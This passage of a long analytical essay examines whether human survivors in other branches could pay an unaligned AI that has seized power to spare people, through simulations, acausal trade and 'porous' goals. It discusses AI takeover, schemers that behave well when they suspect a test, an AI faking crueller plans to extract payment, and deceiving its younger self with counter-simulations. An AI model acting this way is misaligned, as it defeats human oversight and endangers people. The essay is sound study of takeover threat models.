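A model may also recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues put beliefs about the grader into the training documents partly because a capable model may see through a preference stated only in the instructions. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5, a more recent OpenAI model, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. A schemer that suspected a test would also have strong reason to behave as the user preferred.

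Even accurate knowledge of an AI's motives during training could go out of date, because the AI could later reflect on its goals and revise them. Mallen thinks the most important gap in the behavioural selection model is that it leaves out this kind of reflection. Habryka expects reflection to be one of the main things that shape the motives of powerful AIs.

Bostrom argued that final goals tend to last because an agent that wants paperclips will make more of them if it still wants them tomorrow, so it will resist any change to that goal. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that simplifies a goal so that it has less to store, or one that makes keeping promises a goal so that others can trust it. His argument also assumes that the agent already has a clear goal to protect. A kludge has a collection of drives that may conflict, and its eventual goal could depend on which conflict it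 happens to think about first.

How much an AI's reflection matters depends on the deal. Under Matolcsi's plan, a young AI would commit to the deal before it becomes much cleverer, so survivors mainly need to know what AIs want at that stage. If an AI takes as long as it likes to decide, as in the version without simulations, survivors have to forecast what it will want after it finishes thinking.

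Forecasting is harder still because other AIs may design the AI that ends up in control of a branch, perhaps shaping its motives in fine detail rather than leaving them to training. Mallen and Shlegeris think the motives of such an AI might be nearly impossible to predict with a model like theirs. An AI that could design its successor reliably would probably pass on its own goal, so the original motive would still be a good guide. If it tried and failed, as its own makers had, the survivors would have to predict the results of both failures.

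### What survivors would know

Survivors could study all this in ways no researcher can today. They would have the records and computing power to rerun the last years before their own AI arrived, as Matolcsi suggested. They could let each AI in the reruns reflect and build successors to see what goals result. They could also inspect the inner workings of the AI they built and compare its motives in training with what it wanted centuries later.

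With that much computing power, chance variation between runs would hardly matter. Suppose a training method produces a thousand equally common value types, and survivors run it a million times. Each type would turn up about a thousand times, so the survivors would typically know its frequency to within about 3%, or about a twentieth of a bit. That error is small enough even for the deal in which an AI that faces rivals gives up a year and the survivors spend only a ten-millionth of their resources.

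Repeating training runs can't correct a wrong assumption about which training method to use. More runs of the wrong method would only give a more precise estimate of the values that method produces, which may differ from those of the AIs people actually built. This matters most for survivors whose branch split off early, because they would have to guess how people in the lost branches trained their AIs.

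Even the nearest survivors' records are also biased, because by definition no unaligned AI took over in their history. If some goals make a takeover more likely, AIs with those goals are rarer in their records than in the lost branches.

Suppose people build two kinds of AI equally often. One wants paperclips and takes over in 90% of the branches where people build it, while the other wants obelisks and takes over in 10%. The AIs that want paperclips then make up 90% of those that took over, but 10% of those in the surviving branches. Survivors who divided their payments according to their own records would give paperclips a ninth of the proper share, an error of about 3.2 bits. Survivors can tolerate an error of 3.5 bits if each AI gives up a billionth of its resources, people survive in a tenth of the branches, and the survivors spend a ten-millionth of their resources. This mistake alone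 would use up nearly all of that tolerance.

They could correct the bias if they knew how likely each kind of AI was to take over. For any two goals A and B, the ratio of A to B among the AIs that took over equals

(ratio of A to B in the survivors' branches) × (odds of takeover for A) / (odds of takeover for B).

In the example, the ratio in the records is 1/9, and the odds of takeover are 9 for paperclips and 1/9 for obelisks. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a correction factor of 81, which raises the ratio from 1/9 to its true value of 9.

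If both goals led to takeover equally often, the survivors could use their records without adjusting them. That might happen if takeovers depended mostly on something unrelated to goals, such as whether a laboratory's security failed. But a laboratory's carelessness probably affects both its AI's goals and the chance of a takeover. A laboratory that uses flawed tests is more likely to produce an AI that learned to cheat, and may also be worse at noticing what the AI is planning.

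The formula doesn't work for a goal that always leads to takeover. No surviving civilisation ever built an AI with that goal, so its share in the records is zero, and multiplying by a correction leaves it at zero. Survivors can learn about it only from theory, from failed attempts at takeover, or from simulations in which they let the AI win. Failed attempts would be especially valuable, because a civilisation that caught an AI in the middle of one and kept a copy would have at least one example of the kind of AI it wants to trade with, though possibly a less competent one.

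## Which goals could survivors pay for?

Survivors could know exactly what an AI wants and still have nothing to offer it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, gains when survivors make some in another branch, but an AI that wants only paperclips it made itself gains nothing from theirs. Survivors would also refuse to support some goals that they could easily advance.

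### Goals that resources serve anywhere

An AI that values resources in every branch is the easiest to trade with. Survivors barely need to know a simulated AI's goal if they hand planets over to it, but if they build things for it themselves, they must know the goal well enough to make something it values.

One object can sometimes serve two goals. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, imagines people who want the world to contain as many duck-like things as possible, but aren't sure whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. They can make things that do both. Matolcsi similarly mentions objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews. Suppose such an object is 90% as good as a proper paperclip and 90% as good as a proper corkscrew. Survivors who make it provide 0.9 units of each per unit of resources, compared with 0.5 units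 of each if they split their resources equally between the two goals.

An AI with diminishing returns may be even easier to trade with. Suppose it values each branch at the square root of the number of stars there that serve its goal, then adds up these values, weighted by measure. If it has 10²² stars in its own branch, giving up one lowers that branch's value by about 5 × 10⁻¹², while the first star that survivors devote to its goal raises their branch's value by 1. Trading one for the other is worthwhile for the AI even if survivors have only about a two-hundred-billionth of its measure. But if the AI takes the square root of the total across all branches, an extra star is worth the same everywhere and this advantage disappears. Survivors would have to know how the AI combines branches, as well as what it wants.

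Timing can matter too. If an AI values things 1% less for each year it has to wait, a planet that arrives after a thousand years is worth only about a 23,000th of a planet now. Survivors who first spread across much of the universe would deliver the planet far later than that. Bostrom points out that an AI might count the years from a fixed date or from whatever moment it is deciding. Survivors could simulate the AI late in their history and deliver the planet soon after it decides, but this shortens the wait only if the AI counts from the moment of decision.

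### Goals confined to the AI's own branch

The AI that values only its own paperclips also comes from Bostrom. He supposes that it dismisses the idea that it might be in a simulation, which leaves it no reason to trade with anyone far away.

Survivors could still trade with an AI that wants to make its paperclips itself, if it took seriously the possibility that it was in a simulation. They could give a simulated AI planets of its own on which to make them. An AI that cannot tell whether it is simulated would then have a reason to spare people, although nothing the survivors do would help it if it is in an original branch.

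Even this fails if the goal concerns something that exists only in the AI's world. For example, an AI that wants to rule the particular people who made it has no use for ten empty planets. Matolcsi adds that such an AI might lose interest in its goal if it learned that the people around it were actors or had no experiences.

An AI that wants reward may have a similarly narrow goal. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes wanting reward for the current training episode from wanting it for a larger self, such as every model with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An AI that cares only about its current episode would not value reward in another branch. An AI that cares about every model with its weights would value it, but only if survivors ran a model with exactly those weights. Survivors could not guess billions of numbers, so they would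 have to rerun the training faithfully in many surviving branches, to make each set of weights turn up about as often as it does among the AIs that took over.

### Survival, reward and finished tasks

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, many AIs that seek reward or something close to it would be content with things that take few resources to provide. But an AI that has taken over controls its own hardware and reward, so it can provide these things for itself. Survivors in another branch can add almost nothing beyond affecting what happens to the AI if it turns out to be in one of their simulations.

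Matolcsi therefore offers such an AI the security described earlier, and thinks survivors could ask for much more than one planet in return. A simulated AI is certain to survive if it hands its world to a successor with human values, but has only a 50% chance if it just spares people. Let p be the AI's probability of being simulated, and d the extra risk it runs in an original branch by trusting the successor. Handing over its world is better than only sparing people if

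0.5 × p > d × (1 − p).

If p is one in ten, the AI should hand over its world as long as d is below about 5.6%. An AI that wanted galaxies would refuse, because it would lose nearly everything it had in an original branch, but one that only wants to survive has little use for them.

The same offer would suit an AI that wants to finish a large but limited task itself, such as calculating some enormous number of digits of pi. Other versions of that goal are harder to serve. If the AI only wants somebody, somewhere, to calculate the digits, and it believes in many worlds, it can assume that somebody already has. If it wants this done in as many branches as possible, survivors can do it in theirs, but they have to choose the right task, because the digits of any other number would be useless to the AI.

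Matolcsi conceded that his larger request relies on the AI not being updateless. He noticed himself that the AI could keep the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let all those copies live for ever. An updateless AI chooses among whole policies, and a universe has room for far more copies than survivors are likely to rescue. Matolcsi didn't know how to weigh this against handing over power. He thought the AI would still grant the smaller request, because sparing the Earth takes so little and improves the AI's chances if people are simulating it.

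Greenblatt also objected that anyone else could make the same offer. If an AI would give up a universe for a better chance of survival, many civilisations would compete for that universe, and humans would not get much of it. Matolcsi had hoped that humans would be the first simulators the AI thought of, but on reflection he found this less likely.

Real AIs may also combine modest wants with ambitious ones. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give an AI whatever it wants that is easy to provide, such as reward, unless they catch it undermining them. It also warns that this could backfire. If 90% of an AI's motivation is for things that are easy to provide and 10% is for power, satisfying the 90% would leave the desire for power driving its behaviour. An AI that has taken over will already have satisfied its modest wants, so survivors would need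 to offer something that suits the remaining 10%, and they could get this wrong even if they had identified its main motive correctly.

Developers can at least ask an AI what it wants, though the answers may not help much. In a small trial for the same essay, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own. It declined to choose a payment in one of two attempts, and in the other it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more if it completed the task.

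### Goals that survivors would refuse to support

Matolcsi considers it fairly likely that an AI trained on human data will have strong preferences about people or other sentient beings. Some of these might be pointless but tolerable. For example, he wouldn't much mind an AI filling its planets with rats on heroin, and would treat that AI like one that wants paperclips. Other goals would make giving the AI any planets an atrocity.

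In those cases, he would look for a substitute. Suppose an AI enjoys hunting foxes more than anything else. Survivors who won't let it hunt real foxes could offer it thirty planets instead of ten, with robot foxes that feel nothing. The AI would find the robots less authentic but still enjoyable.

Survivors need to know the AI's goal much more precisely to offer the substitute than to give it planets. Thirty planets of robot foxes are as good as ten with real ones only if the AI enjoys hunting robots at least a third as much. If it enjoys them a hundredth as much, the thirty planets are worth only 0.3 of a planet of real foxes to it, which is less than the one planet it gave up to spare people. The survivors also have to know what it enjoys about hunting. A robot can provide a good chase, but if the AI wants the fox to be afraid, there is no harmless substitute.

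Survivors who run simulations can settle this by negotiating. Matolcsi would promise every AI that spares its people an honest attempt to find a deal the AI values as much as pursuing its goal on ten planets. Survivors who trade by prediction alone have nobody to negotiate with and would have to work out the exchange rate in advance.

He accepts that some AIs may have goals that allow no compromise. If a fifth of the AIs that took over had such goals, trade could not help people in a fifth of the lost branches, even if survivors forecast the AIs' goals perfectly.

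Survivors might also want to protect more than the Earth from such an AI, since it could fill a whole universe with something horrible. Matolcsi would give it "quite a lot of stuff" for giving up the worst of its plans. This offer is riskier than ten planets for one Earth, because if AIs with crueller plans receive more, an AI has a reason to adopt crueller plans or pretend to have them. The survivors would need to be sure that the AI would have wanted to carry out its plans even without the offer.

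Survivors might also refuse to create an AI even if they don't object to its goal. Matolcsi won't simulate the miserable AI described earlier, which wants paperclips but could never be glad to exist. He also suspects it might regard the creation of miserable copies as a threat and refuse to give in. But survivors who trade by prediction don't have to create it. If it cares about paperclips in other branches, they can make some in their own, and it has the same reason to spare people as any other AI that wants paperclips.

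### When an offer looks like a threat

Soares objected that the simulations are a threat, which a sane AI would ignore. This objection applies only to an AI that cares about its own experience, weighted by the number of copies that have it. An AI that wants paperclips in the outside world doesn't care how many of its copies are in simulations. But if an AI cares about its copies' experiences, survivors can change how well its life goes just by creating more copies, and Soares thought it would be better off if the survivors had never made the offer.

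Whether survivors could pay an AI by creating copies of it depends on whether the AI averages the value of its copies' lives or adds it up. Suppose an AI in an original branch has a life worth 100 units. Survivors create nine copies and give each of them 10 units if the AI cooperates or 1 if it refuses. Cooperating also lowers the value of the original's life to 99.

| What happens | Average per copy | Total |
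|---|---|---|
| Nobody simulates the AI | 100 | 100 |
| Survivors simulate it and it refuses | 10.9 | 109 |
| Survivors simulate it and it cooperates | 18.9 | 189 |

An AI that cares about the average is worse off with the simulations whatever it does, so it benefits from being known to refuse. An AI that cares about the total is better off with them even if it refuses, so it has no reason to see them as a threat.

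Matolcsi replied that he was trying to make deals with AIs that want paperclips or corkscrews, and that he never threatened to destroy either. He also wants to make even uncooperative AIs glad to exist, which is a good answer for an AI that adds up its copies' experiences, but not for one that averages them.

The offer of security is harder to defend. An AI that has taken over an original branch is fairly safe, but survivors would create copies of it and switch off at least three-quarters of those that harmed people needlessly. If the AI averages its chance of survival over all its copies, it would prefer that survivors had not created them. Matolcsi told Habryka that he was asking these AIs for very little and giving them something very good. That is true for a copy that already exists, but an updateless AI would also consider whether survivors created the copy because it was willing to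 accept the offer.

### Giving an AI a goal that others can satisfy

So far this section has assumed that survivors must work with whatever goal an AI has. Bostrom considered what an AI's makers could do beforehand. If they can't give it the values they really want, they could, as a last resort, give it a goal that makes it responsive to other superintelligent AIs elsewhere, in the hope that some of those care about people.

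He calls such a goal porous. It concerns a vast region, but satisfying it in any one place takes hardly any resources. For example, an AI might want every other superintelligent AI to build a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. It can't build the cookies in distant places itself, so it has a reason to do what the AIs there want in return for building them.

The makers would combine this with the main goal they were trying to install. Let U₁ measure success at the main goal and U₂ be the fraction of superintelligent AIs that build a cookie. When U₁ is positive, the AI maximises roughly

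U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where γ sets how much the cookies matter. If the makers botch the main goal and get an AI that wants only its own paperclips, it will still want cookies, so it becomes possible to pay it.

In Bostrom's example, the AI can reach 10¹¹ galaxies and γ is 0.1. He writes that it would give up 10⁹ galaxies to get 1% of other AIs to build a cookie. His formula gives 10⁸, because the cookies raise the total by only a thousandth. He then assumes that other AIs capture 1% of this gain, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. That leaves people 100 galaxies rather than the thousand he calculated, which is still an enormous amount.

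Survivors would need to give these AIs very little in exchange for sparing people. Suppose an AI would lose a hundred-millionth of its resources by sparing people. With γ at 0.1, it gains from the deal if survivors' AIs make up more than one in ten million of all superintelligent AIs, by measure, and each builds a cookie that it would not have built otherwise. If survivors' AIs were that rare, survivors would have to give up about a tenth of their resources to compensate an ordinary paperclip maximiser.

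Survivors also wouldn't need to know the exact cookie recipe. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI could easily build a septillion (10²⁴) different cookies if each fit on a floppy disk. So survivors could have almost 80 bits of uncertainty about the recipe and still build every candidate. Each wrong guess would waste only a file, far less than the planets wasted by a wrong guess about paperclips.

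People must be able to program the recipe into an AI, and a distant superintelligent AI must be able to guess it. But other civilisations at a human level should not discover it by chance, because they would make cookies without being able to offer anything useful in return. Bostrom suggests that only cookies made by superintelligent AIs could count towards the goal.

He rejects the human genome as a recipe because it wouldn't keep strangers out in a crowded universe. So many species would have built AIs that want their makers' genome that a stranger could make almost any plausible genome and find some AI that wanted it. In a sparsely populated universe, probably nobody else has human DNA, so the genome could limit trade to AIs from human-like civilisations. Survivors in nearby branches do have human DNA, so they could make what the AI wants.

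Whether trade can work also depends on how the AI counts cookies. Suppose it wants a cookie in every region the size of the observable universe, and only one region in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligent AI. Trade would then add cookies to too few regions to make a noticeable difference, so the AI will ignore cookies. Counting the fraction of superintelligent AIs that build a cookie avoids this problem, but encourages AIs to copy themselves to gain influence. Bostrom would count only AIs that arose independently, though they would still gain influence by preventing others from arising.

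If there were too many builders, the AI would also have to split its favours among them until each builder's share was worth no more than the small effort of making a cookie. Bostrom proposes that the AI care only about a limited number of its nearest neighbours, which might exclude the survivors. And if other AIs want the same kind of cookie, builders may make it anyway, leaving this AI no reason to do anything in return. He therefore proposes counting only cookies built specifically to trade with this AI. The AI's makers would then have to program it to compare what the builders did with what they would have done if it had wanted something else.

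All this assumes that makers who fail to give an AI their main goal can still make it want the cookies. Bostrom was writing about an AI whose goals people program directly, but today's developers train their AIs. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what training does, an AI that was supposed to want a certain file in every branch might end up wanting something else that appeared alongside that file in training. Survivors would then have to guess what it wants again.

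## Can the AI work out who is paying and what they want?

An AI that has taken over its branch will never meet anyone who might trade with it, so it also has to guess who they are, what they want in return and how much they would give. According to the GreaterWrong entry *acausal trade*, an agent need not know what its partners are like, or even whether they exist, but it may have to estimate how likely it is that agents with particular goals exist. Trade between branches can save people only if the AI gives enough weight to agents who want people left alive.

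### Too many possible payers

Matolcsi says his plan could fail if the AI can't work out who might be simulating it or what they want. Many kinds of civilisation might have reasons to simulate the years in which Earth builds superintelligent AI, and they might want very different things from the AI. If none of them stands out, the AI may ignore them all and do what it wanted to do anyway. Or it may try to please the civilisation that seems most likely to be simulating it, which may not care about people.

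Matolcsi answers that the AI could identify one obvious candidate, since those most likely to be interested in this planet at this moment are descended from a civilisation like the one it overthrew. These descendants could be people who kept control of their AI, or unaligned AIs. Matolcsi thinks the people have at least as good a reason as the unaligned AIs to run such simulations. The AI should therefore consider simulators who are friendly to humans at least as likely as a human victory.

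Matolcsi wrote his post mainly to give the AI evidence. An AI that reads it learns that a civilisation like ours contains people who want to make deals with unaligned AIs before they know whether they will survive. More successful civilisations probably contained such people too. Matolcsi thinks this is a modest assumption, since several people have already proposed similar schemes.

One of his own examples supports the opposite conclusion. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, people consult an oracle about going to war with aliens. The oracle considers who might be simulating it, and finds that human values are rather unusual and that the aliens' values are probably more common among civilisations. Its simulators are therefore more likely to favour the aliens, so it advises people to give in. An AI that reasoned like this after a takeover might conclude that its most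 likely simulators have no particular liking for humans.

But the AI doesn't have to act on the likeliest possibility alone. Suppose it puts its chance of being in a simulation at five in six, as in an earlier example. Let h be the share of simulations run by someone who would give it ten planets for sparing people. If the other simulators don't care what happens to people, sparing them is worth one planet when

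5/6 × h × 10 > 1/6 × 1,

which is true if h is more than one in fifty. If the other simulators would all give it ten planets for killing everyone, h would have to exceed 51%. Payers who want unrelated things therefore do little harm to the deal, however many there are. The danger comes from payers who want people dead, or who want something the AI can't provide while people are alive.

### Starting with a small group

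In 2025, a LessWrong post on "karma tests" proposed a scheme in which the AI needn't work out who is paying. A powerful civilisation would simulate worlds whose inhabitants are mistaken even about logic, because the simulators edit their thoughts. In one example, old ladies who have mastered magic rule such a world and never notice that magic is impossible. The simulators watch how these rulers treat the weak, replace anyone they torture with actors, and later reward the rulers if they were kind. Even an AI certain that people could never have won couldn't rule out being in such a test. The author hoped it would therefore spend perhaps a billionth of the universe on kindness to anyone weaker than itself.

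Matolcsi replied that the AI wouldn't know whom to be kind to. It would have as much reason to help octopuses, or even rocks, since the simulators might be crystal people who hate to see rocks broken in other universes. The author wanted the AI to help every weaker agent, since 10²² stars have room for humans, octopuses and insects. Matolcsi thought the room would run out if the AI counted more things as agents, or as existing. He granted that this objection applies to some extent to every proposal for simulations or acausal trade.

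His solution, which he says came largely from a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is to begin with a small group that most of its own members would also choose. Such a group would be a Schelling point, an option that people choose when they need to make matching choices but can't communicate, because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two people who have to meet in New York without arranging a place might both go to Grand Central Terminal.

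Matolcsi's example is the group of branches that have split since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which he treats as the start of the AI race. The winners in those branches, whether people or unaligned AIs, would trade with one another first. They could then deal as a coalition with branches that split earlier, then with worlds outside the quantum multiverse, and finally with worlds where logic itself is different, such as one where 2 + 2 = 5. He expects the trades to get harder and less effective as the group widens, and has no idea how to please whoever is in charge of the worlds with different logic.

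The date is a good candidate because everyone in the group remembers it. In a branch that split off in 2015, ChatGPT may never have existed, so nobody there would think of that day. But the group also shares all earlier history, so an AI might prefer to start from 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. If the AI and the survivors chose different dates, their groups would still overlap, but the AI might count on payments from people who weren't planning to pay it.

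A small group of branches would make the survivors' forecast much easier. The branches share the same history up to the release of ChatGPT, so survivors know that the people they want to save existed on that day. Soares's worry about histories that merely look plausible then applies only to the few years that followed. The AIs in these branches also learned from much of the same text, and many of the same people built them. Survivors would only have to forecast what a few laboratories might have made from a known starting point, rather than what any human civilisation might have made.

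But a smaller group of branches may also contain a smaller share of survivors. Suppose people survive in a tenth of all the branches that have split since 1950, but in only a hundredth of those that have split since ChatGPT. By measure, there are then nine lost branches for each surviving one in the wider group, and 99 in the smaller group. Each surviving civilisation in the smaller group has 11 times as many AIs to pay, which lowers the error it can tolerate by about 3.5 bits. The smaller group is still better if it reduces the survivors' error about value types by more than 3.5 bits. That seems quite likely, because survivors whose history split off in 1950 would have to guess who built the AI and what it learned from. If the outcome was almost settled by 2022, however, the smaller group would contain hardly any survivors who could pay the AIs.

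An AI could also start with the widest group and serve its partners' average values, as agents do in ECL. It wouldn't need to choose a group, but it would have less reason to think its partners cared about people on Earth in particular.

### Simulations run by the winner

An AI that has won could use Bushnaq's counter-simulations to make its younger self doubt that people are simulating it, and the rarer survivors are, the fewer it needs. Suppose people win in a share p of branches and run s simulations each time. To keep the young AI's chance of being in one of them down to x, the victorious AI needs about

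s × p / x

simulations of its own. In Bushnaq's example, people won in one branch in a thousand and the AI needed 100,000. If they won in only one branch in a million, it would need just 100.

Bushnaq didn't know whether the small share he expected humanity to secure would keep people alive for an hour, a year or a billion years.

Greenblatt replied that about a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources would probably be enough to stop it from killing people. His rough guess was that evolved life controls half of all resources. Even if evolved life controls only a thousandth, he thought it could fairly easily offer enough to prevent the worst killing.

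The AI would also have to reward its simulated selves, and Matolcsi expected it to have trouble outbidding people. If people win in one branch in a thousand and give ten planets in each of a million simulations, they offer an average of 10,000 planets for every original takeover. The victorious AI would have to offer its simulated selves about as much for killing everyone, and it would gain only one planet.

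His reply needs some adjustment for an AI that wants paperclips everywhere. If such an AI gave planets to a simulated copy of itself, neither would gain or lose anything, because the copy would turn them into paperclips just as the original would have. Survivors can offer the AI a real gain because they would otherwise have used their planets for something else. A naive young AI might still count the planets from its copy as a gain and be fooled. But a victorious AI that cared about paperclips in every branch wouldn't want to deceive its younger self, since it would rather have the survivors' 10,000 planets than keep one of its own.

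An AI that wants its copies to survive is harder to persuade, because after a victory it can use a whole universe to give its simulated selves long lives that they wouldn't otherwise have.

### Rival offers

Soares expected most of the competition to come from traders who don't run simulations. He imagined that an AI in another lost branch wants staples and offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip AI turns its last planet into staples. If the staple AI's branch also has more measure than the survivors' branch, the survivors have to make a better offer. Soares suspected that survivors who had enough to make the deal at all would have to give up almost everything they own, and he didn't think the deal would be worth that much to them.

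Two AIs like this often have nothing to trade, though. Suppose both value every planet equally, whichever branch it is in, and both can make staples as easily as paperclips. The staple AI gains from trading two of its planets for one of the paperclip AI's only if its branch has less than half the measure of the paperclip AI's branch, and the paperclip AI gains only if the staple AI's branch has more than half, so they can't both gain. The same is true at any other exchange rate.

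A rival can make a good offer if it has diminishing returns within each branch. Its last two planets are worth little to it, while a first planet of staples in another branch is worth a lot. People who would give ten planets for one Earth are in a similar position. A rival could also make a good offer if some of its galaxies are better suited to paperclips than to staples.

Survivors have to outbid any such rivals. Suppose a rival offers k planets' worth of what the AI wants, after adjusting for measure, for each planet the AI gives it. Survivors must then offer k times as much as they would without competition, which reduces the error they can tolerate by log₂ k bits. If they hold a fifth of the measure, the ten planets they offer are worth 2.5 planets to the AI, so they would outbid a rival offering two but not one offering three.

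The tolerable error for the year's delay is 6.8 bits, using Matolcsi's figure and assuming that people survive in a tenth of branches and spend a hundred-thousandth of their resources. A rival offering twice what the AI gives up would lower it to 5.8 bits.

Survivors face this competition only if rivals want more than the AI can easily spare. An AI with 10²² stars could turn a million of them into staples for rivals and still leave the Earth alone. Soares mentions an AI's last planet, which suggests he expects good offers for everything the AI has, but he doesn't estimate how many offers there would be.

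Survivors might benefit from making their offer first. Matolcsi granted that an AI following causal decision theory might eventually lose a great deal to more sophisticated traders. But if it thought of human simulators first, it would already have committed to sparing people. The post on karma tests gives a reason to expect the AI to think of humans first. Distant superintelligences have no motive to bribe such an AI until it can check whether they keep their word, and it has no motive to simulate them to find out, but people have left written promises that it can read. This advantage may be small, because the AI can't check whether survivors keep those promises either.

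### Working out what people want

The AI must also know what a surviving civilisation would accept in return. In his 2022 post on decision theory, Soares argued that even if people could get an AI to give them something, they don't know how to specify what they really want, which is an unsolved part of the alignment problem. Matolcsi replied that survivors wouldn't have to specify it. During training, AIs learn to predict which of their actions people will reward, and an AI that suspects it is in a simulation has to make a similar prediction about the simulators. This is harder because the simulators have never given it feedback, but Matolcsi doesn't think it is especially hard.

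He asks for little, which makes what he wants easier to work out. He wants people to go on living on Earth, have children and work on improving the place, and he doesn't ask the AI to design the best possible future. He would mostly judge any improvements the AI makes by what people in 2024 would have approved of. The AI has read a great deal by those people and nothing by survivors living a million years later.

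An AI can also allow for its uncertainty without giving up much. If it isn't sure whether people would mind losing the Moon, it can leave the entire solar system alone and lose only one star in 10²². That satisfies many versions of what people might want. Survivors who can't tell whether an AI wants paperclips or obelisks rarely have such an option, and usually have to use more planets for each additional goal they want to satisfy.

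Parts of the request still require judgement. For a billion years, the AI has to stop people from wiping themselves out while interfering as little as possible. One person might think this allows it to monitor every laboratory, and another might call that tyranny. Matolcsi's bonus for improvements is even harder to earn. He suggests the AI might end animal suffering in some way that doesn't bother people, or run a pleasant simulated afterlife for those who agree to it.

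Matolcsi asks much more of an AI that wants only to survive or to finish a limited task. It is supposed to hand its world to a successor that shares human values. He has no clear definition of such a successor, but he expects that survivors will have one and that the AI could work out what they would reward. Soares's objection is much stronger here, because a successor that got human values slightly wrong would control everything.

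The payers may not be human. Soares's best guess was that a coalition of kind aliens would outbid humanity's surviving relatives. He also said of the insurance pool that aliens might buy something many humans would not survive. Other aliens might want humans for their own purposes and change them to suit. In either case, the AI could understand exactly what the payers wanted, provide it, and leave people on Earth worse off than they would have chosen to be. Survivors from a branch that split off after ChatGPT's release are much less likely to buy such an outcome, since they would be trying to save their own friends and families.
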